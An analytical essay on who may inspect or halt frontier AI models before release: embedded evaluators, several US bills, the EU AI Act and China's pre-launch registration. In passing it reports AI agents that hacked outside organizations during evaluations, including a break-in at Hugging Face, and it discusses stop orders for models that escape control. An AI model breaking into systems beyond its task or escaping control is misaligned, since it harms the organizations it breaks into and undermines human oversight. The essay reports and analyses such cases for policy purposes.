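Who controls an inspection matters more than who pays for it. Banks and reactor owners also pay for their inspections, but they can't choose the inspector, limit the visit to six weeks or end it.

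### Do inspectors without power change anything?

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

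His doubts about METR's independence are reasonable, but few people have the skills to do this work, and many of those who do have worked or socialized with AI developers. The same is true of nuclear engineers and their industry. The NRC limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant partly for this reason. An AI evaluator could adopt similar limits and publish its staff's ties to AI developers, as METR has begun to do.

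The main argument for having evaluators on site is that they can see what pre-release tests miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Apollo argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that testing the model alone can't check those procedures.

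Apollo is right about what late tests miss, though it also hopes to do embedded evaluations itself. Its example doesn't show that embedded evaluators would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own employees were there throughout and had more access than any outsider would, yet they did not stop it in time. An outside team might have asked how the test environment was isolated, but it might also have been studying something else at the time.

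Evidence from other industries is also mixed. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through the thick steel of the reactor's lid over several years, even though NRC inspectors worked on site. Plant workers found the hole in 2002, when only a thin inner lining was still holding back the pressure. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners did notice many of the problems, and the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed in 2023. Supervisors had legal power over the bank, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough.

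An inspector without power can still have an effect if someone else acts on the findings. Amazon's researchers had no authority over Anthropic in June, yet their report of a jailbreak may have led to the order that took Fable offline. A published warning from METR could prompt the Commerce Department to send another letter, or a large customer to leave. METR therefore has more influence than its contract gives it. That influence also gives developers a reason to keep evaluators away from anything that might look alarming, especially when nobody knows which findings would lead to a shutdown.

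There is even a case for having some inspectors who lack the power to punish. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots, and the FAA generally agrees not to use them against whoever files them. Pilots report far more this way than they would to an agency that might suspend their licenses. Engineers at an AI company might also speak more openly to an evaluator who can't fine their employer. But aviation also has the FAA, which can ground planes.

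Continuous access could help Alder's hospitals considerably. Evaluators working inside the company might discover during training, three months before the planned release, that the model can break into hospital servers. The maker of the server software would have three months instead of ten days to write a patch. But under terms like Transluce's, the evaluators couldn't publish the result, because the model would still be internal. They could tell Alder's managers and board, who might already know.

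A law could give evaluators a right of entry that developers can't revoke, as food inspectors have, and require evaluators to report serious dangers to the government before release. Neither rule would require approval for any model. Several bills before Congress would require audits, and some include penalties.

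## Which proposals would require permission, and which only access?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the release of frontier models, but its members and AI companies had made several proposals. Two of the best-known bills would require developers to give officials access to a model before release, but would not let them block a model that tests badly. The main House bill and a draft that Anthropic circulated would require neither access nor approval, and rely instead on private auditors and a power to stop a model that threatens a catastrophe.

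### From licenses to tests

In 2023 the leading proposals were for licenses. At a Senate hearing that May, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also asked for audits by independent experts and for safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, released a framework in September. Under it, an independent oversight body would have licensed companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for some high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The framework was an outline, and Congress never voted on it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, was more tentative. It offered licensing as one way to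 enforce safety standards, and letting a regulator punish violations as another. Several of its authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

Altman later changed his mind. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him how much a heavy-handed system of prior approval would harm America's position in the AI race, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". By June 2026 OpenAI's position was somewhere between his two earlier positions. Its support for mandatory evaluations and its complaints about the GPT-5.6 preview showed that it would accept required testing but not a requirement to wait for permission.

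Hawley and Blumenthal moved in the same direction with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), introduced in September 2025, which includes no license. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary of the bill, describes an evaluation program that the Energy Department would have to start within 90 days. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Nobody could deploy such a system, or publish it as open source, unless the developer complied with the program's participation rules. The penalty would be $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

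The bill is close to a license, because it forbids deployment until the developer has taken part and handed over what the department requests, which can include the model's weights and training data. But it doesn't set a result that the model must achieve, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly.

The bill also doesn't limit how long an evaluation can take. Officials who disliked a model could keep asking for more material, and the developer could not safely release the model while a request was outstanding, so the release might be delayed indefinitely.

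### Proposals to block a model

Other proposals let developers release models without permission but give the government a way to block them. Anthropic published a framework of this kind in June 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the timing deliberate, since the company was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to go public while Congress negotiated over whether to override state AI laws.

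In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar worked on a draft that would reportedly let the Commerce Department block a model and let the developer challenge that decision in federal court. The AI Kill Switch Act is also about turning models off rather than approving them. Under any of these proposals, officials could not hold up a release unless they had examined the model and found a problem.

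### Warner's 21 days

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S. 5061) on July 21, 2026. His office wrote in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) that the bill would establish "a mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models. Developers would have to give access, but officials would not have to finish testing and developers would not have to fix anything, so the bill is less strict than that description suggests.

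The access is very broad. At least 21 days before release, the developer would have to give the NSA the model's weights, configuration files and the software needed to run it. In return, the NSA would share guidance for "voluntary vendor actions" against security threats. Operators of critical infrastructure and the companies that make their software could also test the model in a secure environment before its public release. This testing would help the hospitals in the earlier example more than the 21 days alone, because the people who could fix the servers would see the problem themselves.

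Warner's bill covers a model if it performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition would include a small, efficient model that falls below a computing threshold, but a developer may find it hard to tell whether its model is covered. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, made up of officials and outside experts, would develop tests to determine this.

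The text published by the U.S. Senate gives the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the board but sets no deadline for the board's tests. The access duty has no start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law. For months, developers would have to decide for themselves whether they were covered, and they would face daily fines if they were wrong. The bill also directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump had revoked 18 months earlier. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they suggest that the bill still needs considerable work before it is ready to pass.

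In September Warner proposed a separate bill, with a 45-day period and an AI Safety Board. The Risk Board in the July bill is a different body, which only writes tests and recommends good practices and has no say over individual releases. If Congress wanted both bills, it would have to decide how the 21-day and 45-day periods fit together.

### A fine worth one minute of revenue

S. 5061 would fine a developer at least $100,000 a day for releasing a covered model without giving the NSA access. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that *Fortune* cited. A full year of fines at the minimum rate would come to $36.5 million, or about 0.07 percent of that revenue.

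The attorney general would first have to give the developer seven days to comply. To comply, the developer would have to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. Suppose that OpenAI then waited the full 21 days before releasing the model again, and lost 1 percent of its revenue during those weeks as a result. That would be about $29 million, equal to 288 days of minimum fines. Keeping the model on sale and paying the fines would be cheaper.

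OpenAI probably would not do that. The bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 and no maximum, so a court could order much more. A company that openly defied the NSA would also have to worry about its government contracts and another export control letter. But these pressures exist without the bill, and a fine that a company can ignore adds little to them.

The same fine would be severe for a small developer. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 million earns $100,000 a day, so the minimum fine would take all of it. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would treat the two companies more equally.

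Under the penalty clause, a developer that has broken the access rule is fined for each day that its model is available without the NSA's guidance. The NSA decides when to issue that guidance and has no deadline. A developer that obeys the law can go ahead if the NSA doesn't respond, but one that has broken it has to keep paying until the NSA does, so for that developer the "voluntary" guidance works rather like an approval.

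### The FRONTIER Act: audits first, then stop orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor the main House bill. It began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft they released with four colleagues two days after Trump signed his executive order. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part separately as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

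The FRONTIER Act does not oblige anyone to show officials a model before release. Its duties instead grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety report by the time of release, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, and register with Commerce |
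| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safety measures are good enough |

Under this bill, the Commerce Department would license verifiers, but only those that could show they were independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing developers. Verifiers would report to the department at least every six months and could examine models that a developer used only internally. The department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had passed turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, which ordinary auditors often lack.

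The bill also creates a small license for developers, though it does not call it one. A large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model unless it files a yearly statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts, and pays a fee. The Administrative Procedure Act counts registration as a form of license. But officials cannot reject a company because its models are dangerous, so the requirement is permission only in a technical sense.

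#### How a stop order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. The order could cover the model's training and internal use as well as its release.

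Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer from earlier, is large enough to need a licensed verifier. On day 20, the verifier discovers that Alder's model can break into hospital servers and decides that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It then has 72 hours to tell the Secretary. On day 23, the Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when Alder receives it. Normally Alder would get a chance to fix the problem and be heard before the Secretary issues an order, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.

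The provisional order can last 45 days, until day 68. Alder has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to hold one and decide. No court can review the provisional order during this time unless Alder argues that it is unconstitutional. Before the provisional order expires, the Secretary can issue a final order for another 90 days, which would keep the model off the market until day 158, and can renew it as often as the facts justify. Alder can challenge the final order in court, but a judge can overturn it only if it is unlawful or unreasonable. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, or about 7 percent of OpenAI's daily revenue, and individuals who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

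The order's main weakness is that it depends on somebody telling the Secretary. If Alder had been slightly too small to need a verifier and had not volunteered for government testing, officials might have known nothing until after the release.

#### Could the June letter happen again?

The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an action that bypassed the procedure. The wording is broad enough to cover informal limits with the same effect, such as the clearing of customers for GPT-5.6.

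This procedure would have given Anthropic much more than it received when Commerce took Fable offline in June. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger, list the conditions for lifting the order, and send a copy to Congress within three days. Anthropic could also have argued that other public models did the same exploit task, because help with a cyber weapon counts toward the danger only if it is "not publicly available".

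But officials could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter cited controls on emerging technology and the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. If he had insisted that these were his real reasons, a court would have had to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of his motive. The act would have made the letter harder to defend, but might not have prevented it.

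#### What the bill would miss

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that the bill would give officials a great deal of information but let them act only on large events. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a model, or any theft of its weights, even if nobody was harmed. But the Secretary could stop a model only if it posed a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that made thousands of small thefts easier would not meet that threshold, because no single incident would be large enough.

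The bill also lets Commerce raise its computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers could train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and officials would need a new law to cover it. This restriction matters more because the bill would stop states from adding their own rules for developers on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The June draft limited this override of state rules to three years, but the July text has no end date.

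### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The 37-page draft is unfinished. Its findings section is empty, it has three possible titles, and the penalties are left blank (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would make Commerce the regulator, have outside evaluators assess covered models every 180 days, and bar states from making their own rules on the same subjects. It also has the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It is broader in covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, although it also includes a revenue test of $500 million.

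The greatest difference is that Commerce could not stop a model on its own. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department would have to petition a federal court and prove that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The court could then suspend the model for an initial 45 days. In the example above, if Commerce learned of the danger on day 23, it would have a week to win its case before Alder released the model on day 30.

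The table compares the four proposals.

| | AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations | Models with dangerous abilities, whatever the developer's size | Models above 10^26 operations, with audits only for large developers | Models above 10^25 operations, with a $500 million revenue test |
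| Who gets access | Energy Department | NSA, including the weights | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Registered evaluators |
| Window | No fixed limit | At least 21 days before release | None before release; stop orders last 45 days, then 90 at a time | None before release; a first suspension lasts 45 days |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Nobody, if the developer gives access | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
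| Legal standard | Taking part in the program | Giving access on time | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
| Penalty | $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $10 million a day for defying a stop order | Left blank |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced, not passed | Introduced, not passed | Introduced, not passed | Draft without a sponsor, under revision |

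The three bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. King & Spalding warned in July that Warner's package was unlikely to pass in its current form before then.

### Why Anthropic wants a judge to decide first

Anthropic has supported government power to block models but opposed several versions of it. In 2024 it asked California to remove parts of a safety bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state punish developers before any harm had happened, preferring to hold companies responsible afterward. By June 2026 it wanted the federal government to be able to block dangerous deployments, but it opposed the order that took Fable offline that month. It has consistently objected to letting officials act on their own judgment without having to prove anything.

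Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft along these lines in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and officials might abuse it, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but he accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the draft with workplace safety law, under which inspectors who find an imminent danger must ask a federal judge to stop the work.

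The events of June explain why Anthropic cares who must go to court first. If Commerce had needed a court order, it would have had to persuade a judge on a Friday evening that a report of one jailbreak justified shutting down a product used around the world. Anthropic could have pointed to eight other models in response, and Fable might well have stayed online.

### Why safety advocates called the draft weak

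Critics of the draft object to the same design because a dangerous model would also stay online during the court case. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. A judge with no training in AI would therefore have to weigh technical evidence from scratch. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not issuing one.

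Mowshowitz thinks the comparison with workplace safety fails because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would take the model down first and argue later. He adds that workplace law already allows something close to this, since a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

One possible compromise between the two texts is that Commerce could freeze a model for a few days, then need a judge's approval to continue. A few days would be enough for an emergency like the one at Alder, and would burden a developer far less than the 45 days that the FRONTIER Act allows without a judge. An open-weight model would justify a somewhat longer freeze before release.

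The critics also objected to the evaluators, who would register with Commerce and certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires them to have a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer developers "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Poor audits would also weaken the power to block a model, because Commerce would have little evidence to take to court. As Mowshowitz notes, an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

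Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. But he says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that does AI research.

Some of the criticism applies to both texts. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both override state rules and use the same threshold for casualties and damage, which Cimino said came from California law. Both also restrict other ways of stopping a model. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft would bar every other agency or official from suspending one, but Cimino wrote that it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. Both descriptions can be right only if the draft bars other suspensions only when they are based on catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act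 does.

Calvin's most serious charge is that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block a model than it is now, because it would also stop state courts from doing so on those grounds. Anthropic has since conceded that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino said the company wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure developers can shut a model down.

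### Do these laws protect the largest developers?

Critics of AI regulation have long suspected that leading companies ask for rules to burden their competitors. Altman's 2023 request for licensing drew this charge. Anthropic faces a similar one over its complaints that Chinese companies copy its models. Some AI researchers think Anthropic's real aim is to get the government to ban open-weight Chinese models, which many American businesses use for free.

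The usual reply is that these laws exempt small companies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, it praised the law for focusing on large companies and sparing startups that are unlikely to develop powerful models.

This reply works well for the FRONTIER Act. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, running at 40 percent of its top speed, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that can afford this can also afford to write a safety report, and it would not need an auditor until it had spent $1 billion on AI over three years. At the 10^25 operations in Anthropic's draft, the cost falls to about $14 million, which many startups could afford, so the exemption would depend much more on the revenue test.

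It works less well for Warner's bill, which has no size threshold. A university or a young company with a sufficiently capable model would have to give its weights to the NSA and wait 21 days, just as Google would. Warner could exempt small developers, but then the bill would miss the small, efficient models that its definition is meant to catch.

Even with a threshold, a law can favor the largest developers by requiring what they already do. Anthropic acknowledged that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and many of its rivals already followed. These companies would pay almost nothing extra, while a new competitor that grew past the threshold would have to build a safety program quickly. The FRONTIER Act would give that competitor 90 days to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor.

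Still, a competitor that has spent $1 billion on AI has the means to defend itself. The FRONTIER Act would also be easier on newcomers than a licensing requirement, since they could release a model without waiting for approval.

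## How do the European Union and China draw the line?

The European Union and China already had laws in force while Congress debated its bills. A developer can put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market without anyone's approval, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, can later restrict the model or have it withdrawn. In China, a company can't open a chatbot to the public until officials have accepted it. The officials' tests mostly concern what the chatbot says, not whether it could help someone hack into a hospital's computers.

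### What a developer owes Brussels before release

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include cyberattacks, biological and chemical incidents and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

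Under Article 52 of the act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model months before release. But notification doesn't start a waiting period.

Officials get more information through the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the act. According to the law firm BCLP, companies that sign the code must send a safety and security report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before they place a model on the market. They must also go through the code's risk process before a significant update, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not (Soares,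 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta has the same legal duties but can choose another way to show that it meets them.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the developer can release the model even if nobody there has read it by the release date.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed other parts of the act. Rules for high-risk uses of AI now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

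The Commission can demand documents and other information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the office or appointed independent experts to evaluate the model, and the provider must give them access. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

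Under Article 101, a provider that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's late-2026 revenue, the maximum would be about $1.5 billion, roughly 40 times the total of a year's minimum fines under Senator Warner's bill.

The access can go much deeper than a customer's. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets European Commission officials ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider turn off logging that would reveal what they tested. The Commission decides how much access it needs, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose how much to give METR and Transluce.

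The same regulation lets the Commission issue something close to a stop order. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures that keep a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the act protects, and the Commission must have made a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the provider has broken the act.

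That second condition matters in the example of Alder, whose model turns out on day 20 to be able to break into hospital servers. If Alder had done little to assess or reduce the danger, the Commission could treat this as a likely breach and block the release on day 30. If Alder seemed to have met all its duties, the danger alone would not justify an interim order, and the Commission would have to evaluate the model first. In either case, the Commission would have to know about the danger, and the act does not require officials to test any model before release.

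A developer might challenge the interim power itself. Article 93 does not mention emergency orders, and the articles on which the Commission based its regulation authorize it to set procedures. Developers could argue that blocking a product is more than a procedure. The Commission would probably answer that the act already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only lets it act sooner.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission makes under the act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out, and can cancel or change a fine. But suing does not normally suspend a decision, so a blocked model would stay blocked unless a judge granted temporary relief.

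### What the Commission has done with its powers

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal talks with providers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers held in reserve. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

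Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too.

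Two of the requests reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission was investigating both companies after their AI agents had hacked outside organizations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). One case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model got into three organizations' systems. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

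The investigation has exposed a gap in the law. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers a developer's internal testing. If they are right, the Commission has the least power in the months before release, when early access would be most useful. The duty to notify during training is evidence against their reading, because it would make little sense if the act excluded every unreleased model. No court has settled the question.

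On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission was not known to have gone beyond requests for information. The AI Office has also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations (European Commission, *Call for participants*), so it may want to put testers inside companies.

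#### Five months to see Mythos

The EU negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, 30 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to get ENISA access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided by June 1 to let the agency join Project Glasswing. The Commission could not confirm that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 until September 10. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then, a week after that model's release.

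The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* treats the two cases as an early example of the AI Act at work, but notes that the arrangement was voluntary. The act's powers may have helped, since they took effect in August and the Commission had said it would seek access if necessary. But American export controls on Mythos 5 probably caused part of the delay, because even after they ended, Anthropic had to coordinate access for partners abroad with the US government. Techzine reports that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

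In principle, the Commission can now compel access to a model on the European market. The Commission would find it harder to compel access to a model that an American company offers only to selected partners, or that the American government forbids the company to share. If the American government forbade sharing, the company might have to break either European or American law, or keep the model out of Europe.

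### China's registration before launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Officials interpret this to include almost any chatbot open to the Chinese public.

The Chinese word for the filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and the measures do not call it a license. Under the older algorithm rules that the measures cite, a company files within ten working days after its service starts. For generative AI, however, officials expect the process to be complete before launch, so in practice it works as approval. China therefore has a form of de facto licensing too. Chinese developers know they have to wait, though, whereas OpenAI had to work out what a White House request meant.

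A company first assesses its own service against the national standard. It sends the results, with details of its training data, blocked keywords and test questions, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Provincial officials review the file and try out the service. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the national office for a final decision. The regulator later publishes the names of the services it has registered. An app that only connects to another company's registered model can use a simpler provincial process.

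The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 1, 2025, an average of about 31 a month between those dates. Provinces had registered another 306 apps through the simpler process. The measures do not set a deadline for a decision, and applicants commonly wait several months. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that one company in Hangzhou failed on its first attempt and received no clear explanation. The company asked others what to change and passed on its second attempt.

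#### Two thousand questions

The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and grew out of a technical document from early 2024. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it in their reviews. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

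The company must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Two other banks, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses the right things. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer, many of them political. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of harmless questions, some of which touch on sensitive subjects such as Chinese history and the political system. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything.

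These pass rates make sense for offensive or forbidden statements, because the harm from one bad answer is usually small. They would be far too low for dangerous capabilities. A model that gave a working attack on a hospital in 5 percent of its answers would be dangerous, because a criminal could keep asking until it gave one.

The standard includes nothing like the British cyber range, so Alder's model could pass without anyone discovering that it can break into hospital servers. It could also fail because of its answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

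Chinese officials know about the other dangers. The 2024 technical document told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for these. A government-backed safety framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons in more detail, but it also sets no pass rate. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but does not itself create a test of dangerous capabilities.

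### The two systems on the five questions

| | EU, general-purpose models | China, public AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer take part? | Yes, by notifying, assessing risks and answering requests | Yes, if the public in China can use the service |
| If officials say nothing | The model ships | The service waits |
| Burden of proof | Developer must document its risks, but officials need grounds to restrict the model | Developer must show that the service passes |
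| After a bad result, officials can | Require fixes, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer | Withhold registration, or suspend a service already running |
| Appeal | The EU's courts | Administrative review or a lawsuit, at some risk to relations with the regulator |

EU officials can demand access to a model, and that power is backed by something like a stop order. The EU's rules are weaker than Warner's bill in that a model can go on sale without any official having used it, but much stronger in that the Commission can act on what it finds.

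China licenses services rather than models or developers. The measures exempt research, a company's internal use and services that the Chinese public cannot reach. A company can train a model, use it to build the next one and sell it abroad without passing the content test. The rules also don't require approval just to publish a model's weights. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek put the weights of its R1 model online for anyone to download. Such releases can't be reversed, so an approval system designed to prevent cyberattacks would need to cover them first.

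### Does a gate stop innovation?

China shows that an approval requirement does not always stop innovation. Its developers have released hundreds of services under such a requirement. DeepSeek and Moonshot have made models that compete internationally, and some American officials worry about losing the AI race to China.

The number of registered services is weak evidence, though, because many are minor products and the count excludes companies that gave up. DeepSeek and Moonshot are better evidence, but they developed their models in a part of the industry that registration doesn't cover. They have also faced American limits on advanced chips, which probably slowed them more than a content test did. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without registration.

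The regulator's choices suggest that it saw drawbacks in stricter conditions for release. An April 2023 draft would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version, three months later, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and added the exemption for research. Even so, Baidu, which showed its Ernie chatbot in March 2023, did not open it to everyone until August 31, about two weeks after the rules took effect.

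Europe has no such approval requirement, yet it has produced few frontier developers, of which France's Mistral is the best known. The lack of a requirement is therefore not enough to produce them. European companies have had less money and computing power than American ones, and most of that gap opened before the AI Act applied. The Act's enforcement powers are too new to have had much effect on which models exist.

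In Europe, a regulator can delay a product without a veto, because the power to fine a company afterward can be enough to make it wait. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google didn't need the regulator's approval, and the AI Act did not yet exist. Bard reached the EU in July, almost four months after it opened in the United States and Britain.

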